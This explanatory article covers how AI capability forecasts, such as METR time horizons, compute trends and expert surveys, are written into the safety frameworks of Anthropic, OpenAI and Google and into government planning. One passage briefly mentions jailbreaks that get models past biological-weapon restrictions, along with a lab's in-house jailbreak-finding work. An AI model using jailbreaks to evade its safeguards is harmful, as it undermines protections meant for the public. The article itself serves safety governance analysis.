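# How AI trend forecasts are used in lab safety frameworks and governance decisions

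## What AI capability forecasts are and which decisions use them

An AI capability forecast estimates what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will gain a particular ability. AI companies use these forecasts to decide how soon they need stronger safeguards, and governments use them to decide which laws and emergency plans to start on now. The forecasts that matter for safety mostly concern three abilities: helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems (automated AI research). The nonprofit METR compared twelve company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they cover these three abilities more often than any others.

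Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the models and run most of the tests. METR measures how well models work as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps with little supervision. It intends the results to inform company risk management and government risk tracking, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group, collects data on the computing power behind models and combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run their own tests and advise ministers. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it revised its own plan.

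### Why a test of the current model is not enough

Safeguards take time to build and have to be ready for the next model, but a test result describes only a model that already exists. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its restrictions on helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic finished ahead of schedule on October 6, seven and a half months later, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

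The company already had a technical path in mind for that job, but some safeguards have none. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It judges the top level, protection against the most capable state hackers, to be "currently not possible", and Anthropic cites that judgement as a reason no company can meet the highest standards alone. A developer that waits for a positive test result before working on such a problem will start much too late.

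Anthropic backed an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models give real help with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Abilities can also appear in a model that nobody has retrained. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, describes how language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. In 2023, Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous new power.

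### From measurement to action

Forecasts help AI developers start work on safeguards early enough. A developer measures a series of models in the same way, fits a trend to the results, and extends the trend past the last data point (extrapolation) to estimate when it will reach a level the developer considers dangerous. The developer then finds the latest date on which work can begin by subtracting the lead time, which is the time between a warning and when the safeguard must be working.

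An invented example shows how this goes. Suppose a developer decides that a model able to finish software tasks that take a skilled person 64 hours would be dangerous without better security. Its best model manages 8-hour tasks, and that figure has been doubling every four months. With a doubling time of $D$, the trend reaches the dangerous level after

$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{64}{8}\right) = 4 \times 3 = 12 \text{ months.}$$

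The better security takes nine months to build, so work has to begin within three months.

A second developer with the same model might make no forecast, test every six months and act only on the results. At its next test, the model would manage tasks of about 23 hours. That would look reassuring because it is well short of 64 hours, but only six months would remain to do work that takes nine.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on the estimated doubling time. If doubling actually takes three months, the developer must begin today, and if it takes two, the developer should have begun three months ago.

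A developer can also build this calculation into its tests by setting an early-warning threshold, a lower level of ability at which preparation starts. In the example, that threshold has to be fifteen months of progress below the dangerous level: nine months for the building work and six for the gap between tests, since a model might pass the threshold the day after a test. At a four-month doubling time, fifteen months is a factor of about 13, which puts the threshold just under 5 hours, a level the 8-hour model has already passed.

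Setting the warning so low can cause false alarms, and if it goes off for every model, people soon stop changing their plans in response. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), one of the founding documents of this approach, METR worried that nobody might manage to build tests that catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

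The dangerous level in the example is a capability threshold, a specified level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what its thresholds are, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model reaches one. Most frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not.

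METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in discussions with companies during 2023. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on September 19, and METR published its own explanation a week later. OpenAI released a beta version of its framework before the end of the year. Google DeepMind (2024) announced its framework the following May and promised to test models often enough to have notice before they reached a threshold. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. By December 2025 METR counted twelve that had done so, and more than half of the frameworks dated from that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight.

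If-then commitments are appealing partly because people can agree to them without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect the commitment to require action soon, while someone who expects such models in thirty years, or never, can sign the same text and expect to do little more than some testing.

But this neutrality applies only to the promise itself. To keep the promise without stopping work, a developer must have the safeguard ready when a model crosses the threshold, so it has to estimate when that will happen. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes a company that expects the capability in some number of years and staffs its security teams accordingly. OpenAI's early framework required hardened security for models that had reached a high level of risk "or are forecasted to reach" it.

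Whether a model has crossed a threshold has also proved harder to determine than the designers hoped. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. Passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, because they were too easy. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said that it had put the safeguards in place as a precaution. If experts with access to a model cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold, a forecast that gives the month of crossing is more precise than the threshold allows.

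The thresholds also change. Google issued four editions of its framework in 23 months, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

### Three kinds of forecast

Trend extrapolation, the method in the invented example, doesn't require a theory of why models improve. Its best-known use is to forecast a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the time horizon for software tasks at about 30 minutes at an 80% success rate, and said it was doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend, they projected time horizons of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and several days by 2030.

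Such dates depend on the pace staying the same. AP (2026) reported in November that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Dates projected from the older trend are probably too late, at least for that company.

Another method is to ask people. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record, said 8%. Forecasters can consider politics, investment and hunches about research that don't appear in any data series, and they can address events with no trend to extend. However, their judgements are hard to check, and the two groups here differ by a factor of two and a half.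 A security team can't derive a deadline from either number, but either is high enough to justify some preparation.

The remaining kind of forecast models the causes of progress, chiefly computing power, better algorithms, data and research labour, and estimates how fast each can grow. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 10 to 30 times a year in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Small differences in the assumptions compound quickly. Bengio and colleagues give both 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold as possible growth in training compute by 2030, which correspond to fivefold annual growth over three years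 and five years.

A causal model can explain why a trend might speed up or slow down, which a fitted line cannot. Shortages of energy, chips or data would slow progress. Automated AI research could speed it up, since better models would add to the research labour that produces still better models. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models of this loop predict that many years of progress at the current rate could happen within months. The speedup depends on how much of the research work AI can accelerate. Vague goals may limit this, as may the long time it can take to learn whether a change to an algorithm has helped. Nobody has measured these quantities well, so a causal model may be badly wrong even when its assumptions are explicit.

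In practice, developers combine the methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, lists forecasting studies, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies as ways to work out which threats to plan for in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

### The decisions that use forecasts

Four decisions depend on these estimates, and the most routine is when to test again. In the invented example, ability grows almost threefold in the six months between tests. If the doubling time fell to two months, ability would grow eightfold over the same period, and a previously cautious warning level would no longer be cautious. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for more frequent tests or different warning levels if the rate of progress has made the safety buffer too small.

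A developer also has to decide whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum splits this decision into two questions: whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, and whether the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. Forecasts help answer both, even though the questions are about the present. A fitted trend gives an expected capability level for the new model, which is useful when direct tests are ambiguous or too easy. In the months after release, users also find better prompts and tools for the model, so the safeguards have to hold against more capability than it showed in testing.

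Anthropic's policy also contains a rate-of-progress threshold, which is based on how fast capabilities are improving rather than on what a single model can do. The company meets it if AI's help with research doubles that pace. METR examined whether overall progress had sped up dangerously, with access to internal data, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

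Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the rate-of-progress threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a document dated one day earlier, the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covers only that model, while the filing concerns where the research is heading. The filing is an unusually clear example of a developer basing a formal safety finding on a forecast.

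Governments have to decide what to prepare for, and they usually move more slowly than companies. If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A single projected date is of limited use in deciding when to act. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, instead drew up four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The survey treated all four as plausible in February 2026. METR's finding nine months later makes a stall after 2025 hard to believe, but it does not show how long the faster pace will last.

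## Writing a forecast into a developer's safety policy

Anthropic could base its November finding on a forecast because its policy contains the words "observe or expect". Other developers have put forecasts in the rule for when to test again, in a warning level below the dangerous one, or in a promise about models that look likely to cross a threshold soon. The wording determines how much warning a developer gets and what it has promised to do in response.

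### Testing intervals

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared specify when or how often the company will test its models. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if it had four times the effective compute, judged by its performance on relevant tasks, or if it had received six months of fine-tuning, better prompting and similar work. Anthropic measured that work in calendar time because it had no metric for the work's effect.

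How long fourfold growth lasts depends on the pace of progress. In the same document Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold. Together that makes 11.8-fold a year. If Anthropic's own models kept to that pace, fourfold growth took

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 11.8} \approx 6.7 \text{ months,}$$

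so the two conditions came due at nearly the same time. They would respond very differently to a speed-up. At double the pace, fourfold growth takes 3.4 months, and the tests come twice as often without anyone rewriting the policy. The calendar condition stays at six months however much the models improve in between.

A full test had to include "informal forecasts" of whether further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round. (Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it with prompts, tools and fine-tuning.) Anthropic called these open research questions and hoped to make the forecasts reliable enough for judgements about risk, which implies that they were not yet reliable enough in 2025. Its earlier, more precise method set a sixfold buffer between a model and a capability threshold. With a test at every fourfold step, a model that had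 only just passed one test would still be below the threshold at the next. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer. In the same revision it lengthened the calendar condition from three months to six, because constant testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

The burden of proof partly made up for this, because Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. A poor forecast therefore led to more protection. But the lead time was short. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month, and a reassuring result was valid for six months at most. A safeguard that takes nine months to build, like the one in the invented example, would be late unless work on it had begun before any test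 gave cause for concern.

For automated AI research, Anthropic added an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. By the time a model reached that checkpoint, the company aimed to have its next security standard in place or nearly in place, and it would start testing for the full threshold.

METR proposes that developers rely much more heavily on forecasts. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy, meant mainly for companies whose models are still behind the leaders. A developer that adopts it fits scaling laws, which relate training computation to test scores, to estimate how much computation would take a model past each threshold. The chief executive then receives regular forecasts of when that will happen. Once the company's models catch up with the leaders, it also needs a "pre-scaleup safety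 case" before each larger round of training. This is a written argument that the new model will not pass a dangerous threshold for which the company has no safeguards ready. A third party has to approve the argument, and a developer that cannot defend its forecast has to stop training.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has no fourfold rule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The schedule for regular reports does not speed up with AI progress, so in a year of rapid progress the separate analyses would have to provide most of the warning.

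### Early-warning thresholds

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an "alert threshold" below each one. According to version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, an alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Setting one requires a forecast of how much models will improve between assessments, but the framework doesn't include a figure for that.

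The time between assessments is not fixed either. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Google now carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and again for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier finding. It runs lighter checks on versions in between. The gap therefore depends on the release schedule, and a company that releases a new model every eight months needs a lower warning level than one that releases a new model every four.

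Google's definition also leaves out the time it takes to build a safeguard. In the invented example, an alert threshold that fits the definition would be about 23 hours, because a model just below that level would reach the dangerous 64 hours at the next test. Allowing for the time to build the safeguard as well would lower the threshold to just under 5 hours. The alert threshold alone does not guarantee that work starts early enough, but Google does apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level "where appropriate", which Google DeepMind (2025) described as part of its standard way of developing models.

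When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, consulting outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will include safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold instead. This is a reasonable response to false alarms, but it can also gradually weaken the warning system, and an outsider who sees neither the old threshold nor the new one cannot tell which is happening.

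In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to smaller harms. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked level is help with attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". A model that reaches this level needs proportionate safeguards. Much the same abilities lead to the critical level, so reaching the tracked level probably also gives some early warning, without requiring an estimate of the rate of progress.

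OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards if a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", before any formal finding that it has. It also applies its rules for Critical models to models it forecasts will become Critical. The framework does not specify how likely or how soon the crossing must be.

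For AI self-improvement, the High level works as an early warning. A model reaches it when its effect, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI set this level because a Critical model will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and that work has to be well advanced by the time a model reaches High. The level is meant to provide lead time, but OpenAI doesn't say how many months.

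### Thresholds for the speed of progress

For automated AI research, all three companies have some form of rate-of-progress threshold.

Google's threshold is the vaguest. A model reaches the first "acceleration" level if it "has been used to accelerate" AI development and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates.

The threshold is met only after the speed-up has happened, so it gives no lead time. Google sets no figure for "substantially" and no minimum duration. It has a good source of evidence, though, because it can look at how much its own research has sped up instead of relying only on tests.

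OpenAI sets a more exact threshold, classing a model as Critical for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that the model enables the company to produce a new generation of model in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that such a step took about twenty weeks in 2024.

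Requiring the speedup to last "several months" keeps OpenAI from mistaking one lucky release for a trend, but it delays confirmation. If "several months" means four, the company would have gone through about four generations, or some twenty months of progress at the 2024 pace, before the lagging indicator counted. Any useful warning has to come from the leading indicator, and OpenAI's definition gives no test for it.

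### Anthropic's clause in parts

Either of two conditions would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first is that its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second, the rate-of-progress threshold, is that the pace of AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to automation.

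The rate must be double two different baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, $r_c$. The other is the fastest rate it has actually observed without them, $r_h$, measured over at least three model generations. With $r$ for the rate that the company observes or expects, the condition is

$$r \geq 2 \times \max(r_c, r_h).$$

The historical record covers three generations so that one exceptional release cannot determine it. Anthropic sets no minimum duration for the new, faster rate, whereas OpenAI wants that rate to last several months.

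A hypothetical example shows why there are two baselines. Suppose the fastest past rate of progress was 10 points a year on some composite score. Chips then become scarce, and progress is 14 points a year with AI's help but would have been 6 without it. The actual rate of 14 is more than double 6 but well short of double the fastest past rate, so the company has not met the threshold. Now suppose that a spending boom would have raised progress to 12 points a year without AI's help, and the actual rate is 22. That is more than double the fastest past rate but less than double 12, so the company has still not met the threshold.

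Anthropic settled the first of these cases in July 2026. It explained that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, because the trend might continue. It wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The weakness is that if the chip shortage ended and AI kept multiplying the underlying pace by the same factor, the rate would jump from 14 to about 23 points, passing the threshold in one step. The company can act before then only because the policy uses the word "expect".

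That word is the only part of the clause that provides lead time. A company that relied on observation might need a year of doubled progress to confirm the doubling, and by then it would have seen two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. But Anthropic doesn't specify how likely the doubling must be, or how soon, to count as expected. It is unclear whether either a 60% chance of doubling within six months or a 90% chance within three years would qualify.

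The last part requires it to be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or higher productivity in general, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Plausibility is a low bar, and probably has to be, because nobody can rerun the year without AI to find out what the researchers would have achieved. The same difficulty affects $r_c$. As AI does more of the work, the last period without its help gets further in the past, so the estimate becomes less reliable as it becomes more important.

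### Why doubling 9x gives 81x

Anthropic counts the rate as doubled if a single year brings the progress that two baseline years would have brought. Its example is a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold growth in effective compute. Growth of this kind multiplies from year to year, so two such years give

$$9 \times 9 = 81,$$

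and a company moving at twice the baseline rate would show 81-fold growth in one year.

The pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth multiplier, so doubling the multiplier from 9 to 18 does not double the pace. At ninefold a year, 18-fold growth takes $\ln 18 / \ln 9 \approx 1.3$ years, so a company that achieved it in one year would be moving only 1.3 times as fast as before. On the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would mean growth of $9^5$, or about 59,000-fold, in a year, although OpenAI measures against its own pace in 2024 and does not use effective compute.

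AI researchers can improve algorithms quickly, but they cannot build chip factories at the same speed. If computing power still only triples in this example, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which means three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year. Anthropic warns in the same footnote that doubling the inputs to research, such as researchers' productivity, does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

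### From a fixed baseline to a moving one

Anthropic's earlier definition measured acceleration against a fixed baseline. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) split the threshold for automated research in two. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The higher was dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic would recognise if it "observed or projected" that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

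It put average growth at 35-fold a year, multiplying 4.2-fold growth in computing power, 2.8-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency and an informal guess of threefold for improvements after training. Over two years, that compounds to 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 81 in the current policy, so the difference does not show that the company made its threshold twelve times easier. The 35 is an estimate that includes work after training, while the 9 is an illustration that does not. Without the threefold guess, the older baseline falls to 11.8-fold and its square to about 140.

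The current wording mainly changes what someone needs to know to apply the test. Under the old definition, which used a fixed window, an outsider could make a rough check from public data on computing power and algorithms. But a year of enormous spending on chips could meet that definition with no automation at all, and a rival's model could meet it as easily as Anthropic's own. The current wording rules out the spending boom, but its baseline rests solely on the judgement of people inside the company.

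Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, kept the 2018 to 2024 window but based the threshold on whether a model "could compress" two years of that progress into one, rather than on the actual pace of progress. The company revised the definition in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the wording changed twice in under five months, findings made under different versions are hard to compare.

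Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 also dropped the lower threshold. That threshold was a first step, at which Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic now writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure.

### Who decides, and what follows

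| Design | What the developer has to measure | Lead time | Who decides | What follows from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval (Anthropic, 2025) | Growth in effective compute since the last full test, and months of later improvements | Six months at most between tests | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A full test, then stronger safeguards if the company cannot show a safe distance |
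| Alert threshold (Google) | Closeness to the critical level, and likely progress before the next assessment | Up to one gap between assessments | Google's internal governance bodies | A response plan, which may bring in safeguards or update the alert threshold |
| Critical self-improvement (OpenAI) | Time per model generation against 2024, or whether a model is a superhuman researcher | None from the lagging indicator | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from its Safety Advisory Group | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
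| Doubled rate of progress (Anthropic, July 2026) | Overall pace, two baselines and the part automation plays | As far ahead as the company is willing to forecast | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, and outside review |

In every row except METR's template, under which a third party can refuse to let training continue, the developer judges its own case. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, see each Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Their approval is necessary only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those from other developers. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees decisions that the leadership has made.

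Outside reviewers have a weaker role at Anthropic, where they cannot block anything. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, the company plans to have at least one independent party review its Risk Reports. It must do so if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

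OpenAI attaches the strictest consequence to crossing a threshold, a halt to further development. But the halt lasts only until the company has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard, and the company itself decides what that standard is. The beta version of OpenAI's framework scored the risk that remained after safeguards and allowed further development only if the score was "high" or below. The 2025 version replaced the scores with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

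OpenAI has since had to apply the rule. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, for cybersecurity, after warning earlier that the model might reach that level. OpenAI was already revising the framework by then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Google has loosened the requirements in its safety framework. Under the first version, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold if safeguards were not ready in time, or add protocols to keep models from reaching a critical level without them. Under version 3.1, Google requires deployment safeguards for external release and risky internal uses, but "not further development". It recommends a security level for each threshold but may accept a lower one, for instance if other developers apply that lower level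 to similar models.

### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to at least protect its model weights against state-level attackers. If it could not, and interim measures were not enough, it would have had to restrict deployment and further training. Since version 3.0, the policy has had one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against state-level attackers is now in the industry column.

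Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, and if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, agree that the problem is real but criticise several parts of Anthropic's response. They think that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that disclosing high risk in a Risk Report will alarm the public less than a pause would. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such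 as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval above a certain level of capability. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

They still came to a mostly favourable view. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar ones. Anthropic also kept all the safeguards it had in place.

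One argument they report is that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed under the old policy, because doing so could trigger very expensive security work or a pause. This pressure is especially strong when a threshold depends on what the company expects, because the company can always lower its forecast a little. Reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold should make honest declarations easier. Anthropic's finding in November fits this account, though it could also have made the same finding under the old rules. The drawback is that a declaration now commits the company to much less.

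The policy still includes commitments to delay, but they depend on another forecast. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at or near this level have strong safety measures, it will also delay to match them. To apply either commitment, Anthropic has to predict when competitors will reach a level that it finds hard to identify in its own models. It admits that it will often lack the information it needs. Since April, the policy has also stated that the company may pause in other circumstances.

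The other two companies also take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, it must avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google recommends its highest security level for models that could automate any of its AI research teams, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt that level.

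Shared thresholds would remove some of the need to guess about rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary from December, OpenAI has proposed a series of thresholds, and every developer would have to show adequate safeguards at each one before going further. OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It also reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had weakened its competitive position. It has not yet proposed where to set the first threshold.

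## Measuring capability and fitting a trend

To work out when a model will reach a threshold, or whether progress has doubled, a developer needs a measure of capability that it can plot against time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that models do so well that the test no longer tells them apart. Two measures cover a longer span than a single benchmark usually can. METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take skilled people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links dozens of benchmarks through the models that were tested on more than one of them.

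### Timing people and testing models

In March 2025, METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Sixty-six of the tasks take 30 seconds or less, which allowed the researchers to measure models from before 2023.

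The researchers then paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. The researchers had to estimate the time themselves for 21 tasks.

These people were new to the code they worked on, which greatly affects the scale. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task therefore takes a new hire or a freelancer about two hours, but someone who knows the project might finish it in minutes.

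Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, using a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what the human professionals achieved. Similar tasks each count for less, so a large group of near-copies can't dominate the result.

### Reading off the 50% and 80% points

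Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person. The fit gives $h$, the model's time horizon, and $\beta$, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

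Suppose an invented model attempts 20 tasks at each of four lengths:

| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17 | 85% | 85% |
| 16 minutes | 13 | 65% | 64% |
| 64 minutes | 7 | 35% | 36% |
| 256 minutes | 3 | 15% | 15% |

The curve that makes these results most likely has $h = 32$ minutes and $\beta \approx 0.84$. The horizon falls halfway between 16 and 64 minutes on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is the same distance. To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8 and solve for $t$:

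$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}} = \frac{32}{4^{1/0.84}} \approx 6 \text{ minutes.}$$

The real models show a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the gap is fivefold and horizons double every seven months, a model that succeeds at eight-hour tasks 50% of the time arrives about 16 months before one that succeeds 80% of the time. If a safety policy sets its threshold at "eight-hour tasks" without a success rate, the developer can choose between those dates.

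A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

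### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date:

$$\log h = a + b \times \text{date}, \qquad D = \frac{\log 2}{b}$$

The slope $b$ gives the doubling time $D$. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so the horizon takes the same time to double from one minute to two minutes as from one day to two days.

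Suppose the developer of the 32-minute model releases three more at six-month intervals, with horizons of 64, 256 and 512 minutes. The four models are then 0, 1, 3 and 4 doublings above the first model's horizon. The best-fitting line rises by 0.233 doublings a month, which gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. Using only the first and last models would give 4.5 months.

Kwa and colleagues fitted the line to 12 models released between 2019 and 2025, each among the most capable of its time. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The researchers took o3's position well above the line as a sign that progress might have sped up since 2024.

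They also extended the line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. From 110 minutes, that takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167 \times 60}{110}\right) \approx 6.5 \text{ doublings,}$$

or 3.7 years at 207 days each, which would be about the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate was mid-2029. It came out later because the researchers extended the fitted line, and o3 was ahead of that line. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, they thought the month-long horizon could arrive in 2027 or even late 2026.

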